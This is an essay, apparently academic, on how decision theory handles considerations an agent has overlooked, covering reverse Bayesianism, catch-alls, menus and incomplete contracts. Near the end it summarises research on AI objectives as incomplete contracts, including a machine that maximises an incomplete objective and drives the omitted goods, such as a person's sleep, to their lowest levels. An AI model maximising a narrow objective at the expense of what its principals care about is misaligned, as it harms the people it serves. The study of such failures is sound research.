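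### Experiences you can't imagine beforehand

Mahtani leaves open whether any of this applies to radically new concepts or to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. One of Paul's examples is becoming a parent. Paul thinks you can't know what parenthood will be like for you until you have a child, even if you read about it and talk to parents. The argument builds on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and still has something to learn when she first sees colour. Paul concludes that if your decision about having a child depends on what parenthood would be like, you can't make it rationally in the usual way, because you can't tell how good or bad the experience would be.

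The student has probably missed her family before, so once the subject comes up she can imagine missing them again. Reminding someone who has never had children that parenthood involves love and exhaustion doesn't seem to help in the same way.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, say that the prospective parent lacks awareness. Like the conservationist, the parent can't list every possibility that matters. They might discover a kind of tiredness in which they can still function reasonably well, which would be an expansion of their awareness. Or they might realise that how much they enjoy other people's company as a parent depends on how sociable their child is, which would be a refinement.

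Their main argument is that other explanations make the problem sound too ordinary. This seems right for the unfamiliar tiredness but less so for Mary. She knows that people see red and that she will soon find out what it is like, so she has already thought of the possibility. She just doesn't know what it will be like or how much she will enjoy it. Steele and Stefánsson recognise that Paul is mostly concerned with unknown values, and reply that a vaguely described outcome can stand in for possibilities you can't yet specify.

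Steele and Stefánsson also disagree with Paul about whether you can choose rationally when deciding whether to become a parent. They suggest you ask how someone with your present beliefs and preferences, but more awareness, would value becoming a parent. If you think there is a 0.75 chance that this person would value it at 8 and a 0.25 chance at −4, you should value it at 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5. This is hard if you have no idea what the probabilities are, though they think other people's experience and your own past decisions give you some evidence.

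This gives your utility function an entry for parenthood, but the 5 is only an estimate, and it leaves out the details that would explain why parenthood is worth 8 or −4 to you. It may also be unclear whose values you are estimating. If having a child changes what you fundamentally care about, your later judgment may not be evidence of your values today. Steele and Stefánsson think you should defer to a future self only if you regard that self as more enlightened, not just different. That seems sensible, but you have to use your current values to tell the difference.

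### Values without complete outcomes

Abram Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that there can be facts about what you value without those facts adding up to a complete utility function, which would give a number to every way the world could be. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which makes three claims: the possibilities an agent has beliefs about are complete physical descriptions of the universe, the agent's preferences are a function that gives each of these descriptions a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any degree of accuracy.

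Demski would rather start with things an agent can think about, such as "I take this internship". Jeffrey's theory already works this way, and its propositions can always be divided further, so we never have to reach a complete world. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

In his main example, you get 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. Suppose a computer has to work out the value of a complete history by reading it one day at a time. If you never press the button, the computer can never return an answer, because you might still press it the next day. So the function isn't computable, but you can still work out your expected utility on any given day. Suppose you think there is a 1/4 chance that you will press the button on day one, a 1/8 chance on day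 two and so on, and a 1/2 chance that you never will. Your expected utility starts at 0. After one day without pressing it, the chance that you ever will is 1/3, and your expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, the chance is 1/5 and your expected utility is −6.

A critical reviewer on LessWrong points out that this doesn't always work. Suppose we pick a computer program at random and you press the button when the program finishes. We can simulate this day by day, but no computer can calculate the probability that a randomly chosen program ever finishes. The reviewer also thinks Jeffrey's theory gives only a hint of how an agent should revise its values when its concepts change. Demski later admitted that he had set up "a false dichotomy" to make several separate points at once. For example, someone could accept that utilities attach to complete worlds but deny that they have to be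 computable.

Demski's point about propositions is the one that matters for the student. She can value taking an internship at 6 without having a value for every way it might turn out. When she thinks about her family, she might value an internship near them at 9 and one far away at 5. If she considers the two equally likely, they average to 7, which is inconsistent with the 6. She could raise the 6, lower the 9 or the 5, or reconsider the probabilities. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require her to have had the 9 and the 5 before she thought about her family, or imply that they are more accurate than the 6. This shows that she could have had coherent values without a complete utility function, though it doesn't prove that she lacked one.

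### Four kinds of gap

The student may therefore have left her family off the list in any of several situations, and different things would help in each:

| What is missing | Her situation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An objective | She cares about being near her family, and how much is settled, but she didn't think of it | A reminder |
| A weight | She knows that it matters to her, but not how much pay she would give up for it | More thought, or trying out a few offers |
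| A concept | She has never lived away from home and can't imagine what it would be like | Living away from home for a while |
| Any fact to discover | Nothing about her yet settles whether being near her family is worth £500 a month | Making up her mind |

In the first case, a defender has good reason to say "we could simply include it." In the second, we can include the objective, but we can't yet give it the right number. In the third, we can write "living away from home" into her utility function, but she won't know what she is putting a number on.

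An agent may say she doesn't know how much weight she gives a consideration either because she hasn't discovered the weight or because there is no fact to discover, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Sen's idea of tentative incompleteness covers both, since she might arrive at a preference in either case. But if there is no fact to discover, she will be forming a preference rather than discovering one she already had, and two equally careful attempts could lead to different preferences.

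We can't tell these situations apart from ticks and importance ratings. Asking her about the same trade-off in several ways would be more informative. We could ask her to choose between a nearby internship and a distant one that pays £500 more, and on another day ask how much extra pay would make the distant one just as good. If she chooses the nearby internship but then says £200 would be enough, we have little reason to think her utility function already contained a definite number. If she gives consistent answers over several months, it becomes more likely that it did, although she might just be remembering her first answer.

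## Revising beliefs and utilities when a new consideration appears

Once a student remembers that she wants to be near her family, she has to fit this in with everything else she believes and wants. Most work on this problem concerns beliefs, and starts from the standard rule for learning from evidence, which philosophers call conditionalisation. If you learn that E is true, your new probability for any proposition A should be your old probability for A given E:

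new P(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Steele and Stefánsson break conditionalization into two parts: you become certain of the evidence E, and your probabilities given E stay the same. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her rent will rise, a 0.3 chance that it will stay the same and a 0.2 chance that it will fall. If she learns that it won't fall, her probabilities for the other two outcomes grow in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375. Weaker evidence might not rule out any possibility, but it would still only move probability among the ones she started with.

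Now suppose her landlord might sell the flat, which has never occurred to her. She has no probability for a sale, so she has nothing to update. Adding a sale to her list doesn't help. Her other probabilities already add up to 1, so the sale would get a probability of zero, and conditionalisation can never raise a probability of zero. Romanovskiy (2022) gives a short proof in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*. Let A be the sale and E any new evidence. "A and E" can't be more likely than A, so if P(A) is 0, then P(A and E) is 0, and so is the new P(A). Even after seeing a "for sale" sign, the tenant would still be certain that the landlord wasn't selling.

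### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal for adding a possibility comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When you become aware of something new, you take probability away from the possibilities you already had, in proportion to how likely you thought each of them was. If A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities that you had already considered, and P⁺ is your probability after your awareness grows, then

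P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule with someone deciding whether to go on renting or buy a flat. At first you consider only whether the rent will go up. Then you realise that the landlord might sell, which adds a possibility (an expansion). Later you hear that interest rates might rise and make buying more expensive, which divides the possibilities you have (a refinement). With some numbers added, the rule allows this sequence:

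| | At first | After you think of a sale | After you think of interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent goes up | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 if rates rise, 0.36 if not |
| Rent stays the same or falls | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 if rates rise, 0.24 if not |
| Landlord sells | not considered | 0.2 | 0.05 if rates rise, 0.15 if not |

A rent rise is one and a half times as likely as no rise in every column. If you also thought the new neighbours were twice as likely to be noisy as quiet, neither discovery should change that ratio. The rule covers only mutually exclusive possibilities because applying it to possibilities that can occur together would make it inconsistent. For example, the chance of a rent rise falls from 0.6 to 0.48 while the chance of noisy neighbours stays at 2/3, so the ratio between those two chances has to change.

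Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state divides in two. Their main assumption about new consequences is that your preference between two acts should not change if they have the same results in all the new states. Suppose you preferred a £10 bet on a rent rise to a £10 bet on no rise. Both bets lose if the landlord sells, so thinking of a sale gives you no reason to switch.

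The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, so the 0.2 in the table could have been 0.02 or 0.7. Karni and Vierø correctly reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities you start with either, but the tenant's decision may depend mostly on how likely a sale is.

### When the ratios should change

Thinking of a sale gives you no information about the neighbours, but a new possibility is sometimes relevant to old ones. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You are convinced that they are having an affair, until someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should then seem less likely relative to their just being friends, although you had already considered both possibilities.

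Suppose, for example, that before that evening you thought there was a 5 percent chance of an affair and a 95 percent chance that they were only friends. You would have expected a secret visit with probability 0.5 if they were having an affair and 0.01 if they weren't. Seeing the visit raises the chance of an affair to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72 percent. Once you think of the party, a secret visit between friends seems less strange, so you might raise the 0.01 to 0.05. The chance of an affair then falls to about 34 percent.

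Refinements can have the same effect. In Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, you realise that the language of the foreign film might be easy or difficult. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect the language to be easy. If you associate easy language with thrillers, you should now think a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply. Steele and Stefánsson reasonably call this ad hoc. Another defence is that you first add the new possibility with the old ratios intact, and then reconsider the evidence. They reject this too, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. Romanovskiy is more sympathetic, and argues that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part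 of a general procedure for revising beliefs. The party example gives this some support, since your view of how likely an affair was before that evening never changed. But the whole drop from 72 to 34 percent comes from changing your mind about how well friendship explains what you saw, and reverse Bayesianism gives no guidance about that.

Mahtani has a pair of examples that cause more trouble. In the first, which came up earlier, you hear someone singing in the shower of the flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism has these results:

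1. "The landlord" and "a tenant" were equally likely, so they must stay equally likely. Together they still cover everything you are considering, so each stays at 0.5.
2. "The landlord" and "Bob" were equally likely too, so Bob also stays at 0.5.
3. This leaves nothing for the other tenant.

A sensible revision might be 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant, which keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely but makes one of the two tenants more likely than the landlord.

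In Mahtani's second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think all such coins have a lion on tails, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise a few have Stonehenge instead. Formally, heads corresponds to the landlord, the lion to Bob and Stonehenge to the other tenant. But this time heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's, leaving perhaps 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both cases.

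She again thinks that attitudes you already had, here to the other tenant and to Stonehenge, guide the revision. The examples may not require such attitudes. You know that the coin is fair, which keeps your probability for heads at 0.5 whatever is on the other side. You presumably also think that one resident is about as likely to be in the shower as another. You could consciously believe both without having any attitude to Stonehenge. These beliefs just don't appear in a table that lists only who is singing or how the coin lands.

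Steele and Stefánsson also considered a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, under which your new probability for A, given that one of your old possibilities is true, should equal your old probability for A. This works for the tenant, since the chance of a rent rise, given that the landlord doesn't sell, is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, as before. It fails for the coin, where the old possibilities were heads and the lion. Given that one of these comes up, the new probability of the lion is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5.

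Steele and Stefánsson end up with a restricted rule. The ratio of A to B stays the same if Awareness Rigidity holds for both of them and the new possibility doesn't favour one over the other. A sale, for example, rules out both a higher rent and a lower one, so both probabilities shrink by the same factor, here 0.8, and their ratio doesn't change. As they acknowledge, this follows logically from the conditions, so the rule describes when the ratios will stay fixed but gives no further reason to keep them fixed. They conclude that there is no general rule for revising beliefs conservatively when awareness grows. One standard argument for conditionalisation is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept bets that guarantee a loss. That argument has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody can plan for a specific possibility that hasn't occurred to them.

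### Leaving room for "something else"

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesian theory can already represent all these cases, because every case of awareness growth is a refinement. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book. You wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and you have never heard of short stories. If you have probabilities for "novel" and "poems", the theory also requires you to have one for "neither". Suppose the three are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When you find out about short stories, you divide the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for something else. The probabilities for "novel" and "poems" can stay the same. On this view, you can now distinguish some possibilities that you used to lump together.

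Many philosophers object that we can't sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all like "neither", since we don't know what it contains. De Canson replies that we may still have evidence about it. If your friend loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed might expect the current ones to fail. Conversely, you might have no idea which of two familiar possibilities is more likely, such as a novel or a collection of poems from a friend who never talks about either.

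This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't settle how to revise. If you were certain that the book was a novel or poems, "neither" had a probability of zero, and by Romanovskiy's proof no evidence can raise the probability of any possibility we later distinguish within it. Everyone would count the cinema example as a refinement, yet the probability of a thriller should still change. Steele and Stefánsson also object that a model with a catch-all misdescribes people who don't suspect they are missing anything. The tenant who never thought of a sale may not have reserved any probability for "something else".

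### A choice between two flats

All of these proposals concern probabilities. Karni and Vierø assume that you still rank lotteries over the old consequences the same way, so those consequences keep their utilities. But a new consideration can also change how good an option seems.

Suppose you are choosing between two flats. Flat A has a utility of 10 and flat B has 8, so you decide on A. Before you sign, it occurs to you that A might be noisy. You would value it at 12 if it is quiet, since you hadn't counted quiet as an advantage, and at 4 if it is noisy. You think there is a 40 percent chance that it is quiet. Its expected utility is now 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2, so you choose B.

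Like the conservationist with her moth, you had no probability for the flat being quiet before the thought of noise occurred to you. We therefore can't explain the original 10 as an average over the quiet and noisy possibilities, although a 0.75 chance of quiet would give the right number, since 12 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 10. If you had considered noise from the start, put the chance of quiet at 75 percent and then heard from a neighbour about the bar downstairs, your utilities would have stayed the same, and conditionalisation would explain your change of mind.

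Comparing flat A's old utility of 10 with its new utility of 7.2 assumes that both are on the same scale. The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we need to hold the utilities of two outcomes fixed. We can keep flat B at 8 and staying where you live now at 0. Before you thought of noise, an 80 percent chance of A, with a 20 percent chance of staying put, was as good to you as B for certain. Now even A for certain is worse than B, so a change of scale can't explain the difference.

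The set of outcomes changed first, when "flat A" divided into "flat A, quiet" and "flat A, noisy". You then needed a new probability, as well as utilities for two outcomes you had never valued. Your utility for B and all your old probabilities stayed the same, so you complied with reverse Bayesianism even though you reversed your choice.

### Three accounts of what changed

Karni and Vierø's model fits someone who had taken it for granted that flat A was quiet. In the model, "flat A, noisy" could be a newly discovered consequence. The old consequence, "flat A", would keep its utility of 10, so we would have to read it as having always meant a quiet flat. With the same 40 percent chance of quiet, this person would value flat A at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and would also switch to B. The model doesn't fit you, because you value the quiet flat at 12 rather than 10.

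*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) gives a more flexible model, in which people can come to see outcomes as well as states in finer detail. If you conceive of some outcomes in the same way before and after, their utilities may change only through a new choice of zero and unit. Flat B is one of these outcomes. Flat A has been replaced by two finer outcomes, so under this rule their utilities can be 12 and 4 or any other pair of numbers.

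Dietrich allows similar freedom with probabilities. Someone might think a war between two countries is likely, until they reflect that one would have to attack the other and that neither is likely to. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for refinements, the two kinds of attack together would have to be as likely as the war was before. Dietrich's rule preserves probability ratios only between events that the person still conceives of in the same way, so the probability of war can fall.

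Dietrich also defines a stricter "classical" agent, whose utility for a coarse outcome is always an average of the utilities of its parts, with fixed weights. For flat A, the weights would have to be 75 and 25 percent. The definition doesn't require the weights to match your beliefs about noise, but if they don't, it is hard to see what they represent. Dietrich finds it hard to imagine how someone with limited awareness could evaluate an outcome as if they were aware of its parts. People's first impressions also needn't be averages. You could easily be enthusiastic enough about flat A to value it at 13 before thinking about the details, but no weighted average of 12 and 4 equals 13.

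Given your desirabilities of 12 and 4 and your probability of 40 percent, Jeffrey's theory requires "I take flat A" to have a desirability of 7.2. As with the student's internship, it doesn't require your earlier 10 to have been an average over possibilities you hadn't considered. You can therefore be consistent under the theory both before and after the change, but it has no rule connecting the 10 with the 7.2. This seems the most accurate of the three accounts, though partly because it requires less.

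It also allows you to revise in the other direction. Suppose you gave flat A a 10 because you once spent a happy week there. You might then trust the 10 more than your guess about noise, and conclude that the flat is probably quiet. Mahtani's approach suggests another description, in which you were disposed all along to expect noise and to dislike it. In that case your beliefs and values never changed, and the 10 was a mistake about what they implied.

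### One utility function for both choices

A defender of utility theory can still fit a single utility function to everything you did. It gives 10 to "flat A, without having thought about noise", 8 to flat B, and 7.2 to "flat A, having thought about noise". This function never changes and you maximised it both times, but it leaves out what made you switch. If we take it literally, it also implies that you should regret having thought about noise, because you could have had 10 without the thought and now the best you can get is 8. Most people would instead be relieved that they thought about noise before they signed.

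We could instead keep your utilities at 12, 4 and 8 and say that your probability of quiet fell from 75 to 40 percent. This also fits both choices, but at 75 percent it would have been worth finding out about the noise before choosing. You could have taken A if it was quiet and B if it wasn't, for an expected utility of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11, compared with 10 for taking A straight away. If you could easily have gone back one evening to listen but never thought of it, you probably didn't assign quiet a probability of 75 percent. Watching what you do doesn't put the idea of noise into your head, whereas asking you about it or offering you a bet on it would.

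Now that you have thought of noise, checking whether flat A is quiet is worth even more. With a 40 percent chance of quiet, checking would raise your expected utility from 8 to 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6. So unless it is a lot of trouble, it makes sense to listen to flat A before you sign for flat B.

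## Choosing now while expecting to have overlooked something

You can go and listen for noise at flat A only because noise has occurred to you. You might also suspect that you have overlooked something else, without knowing what it is. This suspicion is often reasonable, since people who list their objectives tend to miss about half of them. A defender of utility theory could suggest including the suspicion too, by adding a catch-all such as "something I haven't thought of" to the decision table and giving it a probability and a utility.

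Steele and Stefánsson argue that the catch-all can cover only the possibilities you suspect you have left out of your table and might later be able to specify. It can't cover every missing possibility, because you would need some grasp of the complete set to know what was left over. Limited in this way, the catch-all is similar to other vague possibilities. When deciding whether to cycle to work, for example, you can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

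Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale it would take to combat climate change, and most of its side effects are unknown. Here is a policy-maker's table, with some numbers added:

| | Known possibilities (probability 0.8) | Something else (probability 0.2) |
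|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −60 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Going ahead has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. The policy-maker therefore refrains, even though going ahead is better in every case she can describe. If we saw only this choice and her utilities for the known possibilities, we could infer that she is pessimistic about the rest, but not how likely she thinks a surprise is, since a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −18 would also give −4.

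An agent's descriptions of the possibilities she knows about may also be incomplete. "Severe smog" could mean severe smog with everything else as it is now, or with some further change. If she can fully describe at least one version, we can compare her preferences with and without the vague remainder, but this method doesn't work if she suspects that all her descriptions are missing something.

Steele and Stefánsson think she can base her numbers on experience. Surprises are more likely when a decision is novel or complex, and the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems. This is sensible, but she also needs a number for the surprises that might follow if she refrains, because a warming planet may also bring surprises. If the surprises from refraining had a utility of −70 instead of 0, the expected utility of refraining would be −14 and she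 should go ahead.

Romanovskiy doubts that a catch-all should have a definite probability. He also objects to giving it a likelihood, which is the probability of some evidence if the catch-all is true. For example, it is hard to say how probable a "for sale" sign would be if "something else" were going on with your flat. He prefers to leave both numbers indefinite, and finds no good argument that everyone must include a catch-all. If the policy-maker follows this advice, her table may not determine what she should do.

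### A utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, show how we could derive the missing numbers from preferences. They add a consequence *x*, defined as "none of the above", to the consequences the agent knows about. In their example, a patient chooses between a drug that people have taken for years and one that regulators have just approved. Each drug may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined. A state specifies what both drugs would do, so there are nine states. Suppose their probabilities are:

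| | New drug succeeds | New drug fails | New drug leads to *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug succeeds | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Old drug fails | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Old drug leads to *x* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the old drug scores 0.6 and the new one scores 0.7 + 0.1*u*(*x*). The patient should take the old drug if *u*(*x*) is below −1. If *u*(*x*) is −3, for example, the new drug scores 0.4.

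An ordinary representation theorem would require preferences about an act that leads to *x* in every state. But if both drugs have only familiar effects, nobody could honor a bet that promised *x*, because there is no new effect to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore allow *x* as a payoff only in states where at least one drug does something new, so that the bet can promise whatever that turns out to be. They prove that if preferences over such acts satisfy a version of the usual axioms, there is a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that includes *x*. Under one of the axioms, how you rank payoffs in the states with surprises doesn't depend on what you would get in the other states.

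We can also test whether someone allows for surprises. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one succeeding, but takes the old drug. These choices would be inconsistent if she had only success and failure in mind. They are consistent under the numbers above, because the new drug is more likely to succeed but might also do something worse than failing.

Karni and Vierø take *u*(*x*) to express fear or excitement about the unknown. Steele and Stefánsson reply that it can be an ordinary estimate based on evidence. The difference matters to the patient, because evidence that new drugs rarely have dreadful side effects should change her estimate but might not make her less afraid.

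A single *x* also treats all surprises alike. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) objects that someone may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. Drugs can also bring good or bad surprises. Researchers were testing sildenafil for a different condition when they found the side effect that made it famous as Viagra. Vierø's model allows several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". The drawback is that an outsider can verify that something new has happened, but not which of these unknowns the agent would consider it to be.

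Until the patient discovers a new effect, *u*(*x*) can make her cautious, but her doctor can't learn from it which symptoms to look for. Once she discovers the effect, she assigns it its own utility, which may be very different from *u*(*x*). The probability of further surprises may then fall, as it did when explorers mapped more of the Earth, or rise, as it might have when the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions.

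### Agreeing with your more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson propose a constraint on these estimates, called Awareness Reflection. Under this principle, if the only change will be that you become more aware, your present probabilities should equal the average of the ones you expect to have later. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You have forgotten about mist but suspect you have overlooked something, so you give sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and "some other weather" 0.2. You may think you are equally likely to end up at 0.6 or 0.2 for sun, since these average to 0.4, but you shouldn't be certain that you will end up at 0.2.

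If you were, a bookmaker could sell you a £100 bet on sun for £40 today and buy it back for £20 once you had thought of mist. You would lose £20 whatever the weather. The argument also works if you are unsure what you will think. Suppose there is an even chance that your later probability will be 0.2, and that your present probability of sun, on the assumption that it will be, is still 0.4. You should then be willing to buy:

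- for £20, a bet that pays £100 if your later probability is 0.2 and it is sunny
- for £20, a bet that pays £40 if your later probability isn't 0.2
- for £10, a bet that pays £20 if your later probability is 0.2

You have paid £50. If your later probability isn't 0.2, you get back £40. If it is 0.2, you get £20 from the last bet, and the bookmaker pays you another £20 for your promise to pay £100 if it is sunny. Your first bet covers that promise, so you again get back £40 and lose £10.

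The argument requires you to have probabilities for your own later opinions, which Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge is its weak point. Someone who can't say what she has overlooked may have no idea how it will affect her view of the sun. They reply that you can sometimes predict the effect of a discovery without predicting the discovery itself. That is true, but it means the argument applies to fewer cases. The principle also doesn't determine whether you should change your present opinion to match your forecast or change your forecast to match your present opinion.

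They defend a similar principle for preferences. If you want to go to the beach but predict that you would rather stay at home once you had thought of something you are now overlooking, such as the weather, you should want to stay at home now. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to stop your better-informed self from changing the plan. They contrast this with a father who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, in case he later wants another child. His choice may make sense because he expects his later self to remember less vividly what small children are like. Neither principle applies if the discovery would also change your basic values.

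### Keeping your options open

If you can't predict what you will think, you can at least avoid committing yourself. The economist David Kreps studied this in 1979 by asking how people choose between menus from which they will order later. Suppose you are booking a dinner several months ahead, and there are two equally likely moods you might be in:

| | First mood | Second mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
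| Fish only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Steak only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Choice of fish or steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If you knew what you would want, a menu with both dishes would be exactly as good as the better dish on its own. Preferring the longer menu to either single dish therefore suggests that you are unsure. Kreps proved that under mild conditions we can represent preferences between menus by

V(menu) = Σₛ max U(*b*, *s*),

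where *s* runs over your possible future tastes and the maximum is over the dishes *b* on the menu. In 1992 he reinterpreted this as a model of unforeseen contingencies. You may not know what will happen before the dinner, but you can allow for its effect on what you will want.

Unfortunately, different sets of future tastes can fit the same preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example that we can adapt to someone who simply prefers longer menus:

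| | Tastes in the first set | Tastes in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Curry | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With the first set of tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6, so both sets rank the menus the same way. Dekel and colleagues distinguish such sets by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and curry, and we add a coin toss between fish and steak. The menu's value stays at 5 with the first set of tastes but rises from 4.5 to 5 with the second. Dekel and colleagues prove that if every future taste satisfies the expected-utility axioms, preferences between menus of lotteries fit essentially one set of tastes.

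Wanting to keep your options open doesn't show whether you have overlooked anything. You may want both fish and steak on the menu because you know that you are sometimes in the mood for one and sometimes for the other. Dekel and colleagues "remain agnostic" about whether the agent foresees the tastes in their model. Someone who has no idea that she is missing anything may commit to the fish in advance. And someone who expects to be tempted may prefer a shorter menu, even if she also expects many surprises.

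Later choices provide more evidence. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) shows when the tastes implied by a person's choice of menu match those implied by what she later orders. If they don't match, she failed to anticipate her own choices correctly. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) uses choices over time to help distinguish events that a person hasn't foreseen from events whose probability is merely unclear.

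### Contracts with gaps

Two people writing a contract also have to allow for things that neither has thought of. Oliver Hart's builder could not have agreed in advance what to do about a rule on driveways that nobody had mentioned. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, point out that people who expect unforeseen events have a reason to sign short contracts, because the near future is easier to foresee. People who gave every unforeseen event a probability of zero would not see this advantage.

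Hart and other economists used these gaps to explain why ownership matters. If a contract doesn't say what should happen, the owner of the asset usually decides. But Maskin and Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that a contract need not be any worse because the parties can't describe the future, as long as they can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs.

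Suppose a firm will need a machine part that nobody can yet describe. The buyer and the seller know that it will be worth either £20,000 or £50,000 to the buyer. They will both see which when the time comes, but a court won't. They want the price to be £10,000 if the value is low and £25,000 if it is high. A contract of this kind could work as follows:

1. The buyer announces the value and pays the matching price, unless the seller challenges an announcement of £20,000.
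2. A challenged buyer pays a £30,000 fine and may then buy the part for £35,000.
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller keeps the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay a £30,000 fine too.

A buyer who lied about a £50,000 part would accept at step 2, because the part is worth more than £35,000. She would end up £15,000 worse off than with no deal, whereas telling the truth would have left her £25,000 better off. A buyer who told the truth about a £20,000 part would refuse, so the seller has no reason to challenge her. Both therefore behave honestly, although the contract never describes the part.

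The result depends on conditions, such as Maskin and Tirole's assumption that the relative likelihood of states with the same payoffs doesn't reveal what the parties did earlier in private. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, also stresses that the parties may still do worse than they would with a contract covering every contingency, though not because the contingencies are indescribable.

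Hart and John Moore replied that people can renegotiate. In the example, a buyer who lied could refuse to pay £35,000, expecting the seller to accept less afterwards rather than lose the sale. The seller would then have to pay a fine for a correct challenge, and so might not make one. A textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku adds that we don't see such contracts in real economies. It also describes Hart's later work drawing on psychology, in which a contract sets expectations and a seller who feels cheated may deliberately supply worse goods.

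Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses the tension between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that they can't describe what might happen. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2002), in *Unforeseen contingencies*, try to reconcile these assumptions using events whose probabilities and consequences people know, but which no finite description fully captures. In all of these cases, the parties have some idea of what is at stake. Someone who can say that a missing consideration is worth £20,000 or £50,000 to them knows how much it matters but not what it is, while a person who has never thought about noise knows neither.

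The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this work to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the objective a designer gives a machine to an incomplete contract. An employee hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if nobody mentioned vases, because laws and social norms fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that machines will need some way to fill such gaps themselves.

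### Maximising an incomplete list

Overlooking a possibility can make a bad option look like the best one, as it did for the conservationist with her moth. When an omitted feature competes with a listed one for the same resources, maximising can also make the omitted feature worse. Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They assume that:

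- a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each
- limited resources mean that the attributes eventually have to be traded off
- a machine maximises an objective that increases with some of these attributes and omits the others
- the machine keeps going indefinitely

If the process settles, the omitted attributes fall to their lowest possible levels, because the machine could have used any resources still supporting them to advance its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give necessary and sufficient conditions for the person's utility to become arbitrarily low. Roughly, losses in the omitted attributes must be able to outweigh any gains the machine can make elsewhere.

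Suppose a program plans how you divide 16 hours between work and sleep, and its objective is work. Your utility is ln(work) + ln(sleep), and at first you waste half the time:

| | Work | Sleep | Your utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| After using the wasted time | 12 | 4 | 3.87 |
| After cutting sleep | 15 | 1 | 2.71 |
| After cutting sleep further | 15.99 | 0.01 | −1.83 |

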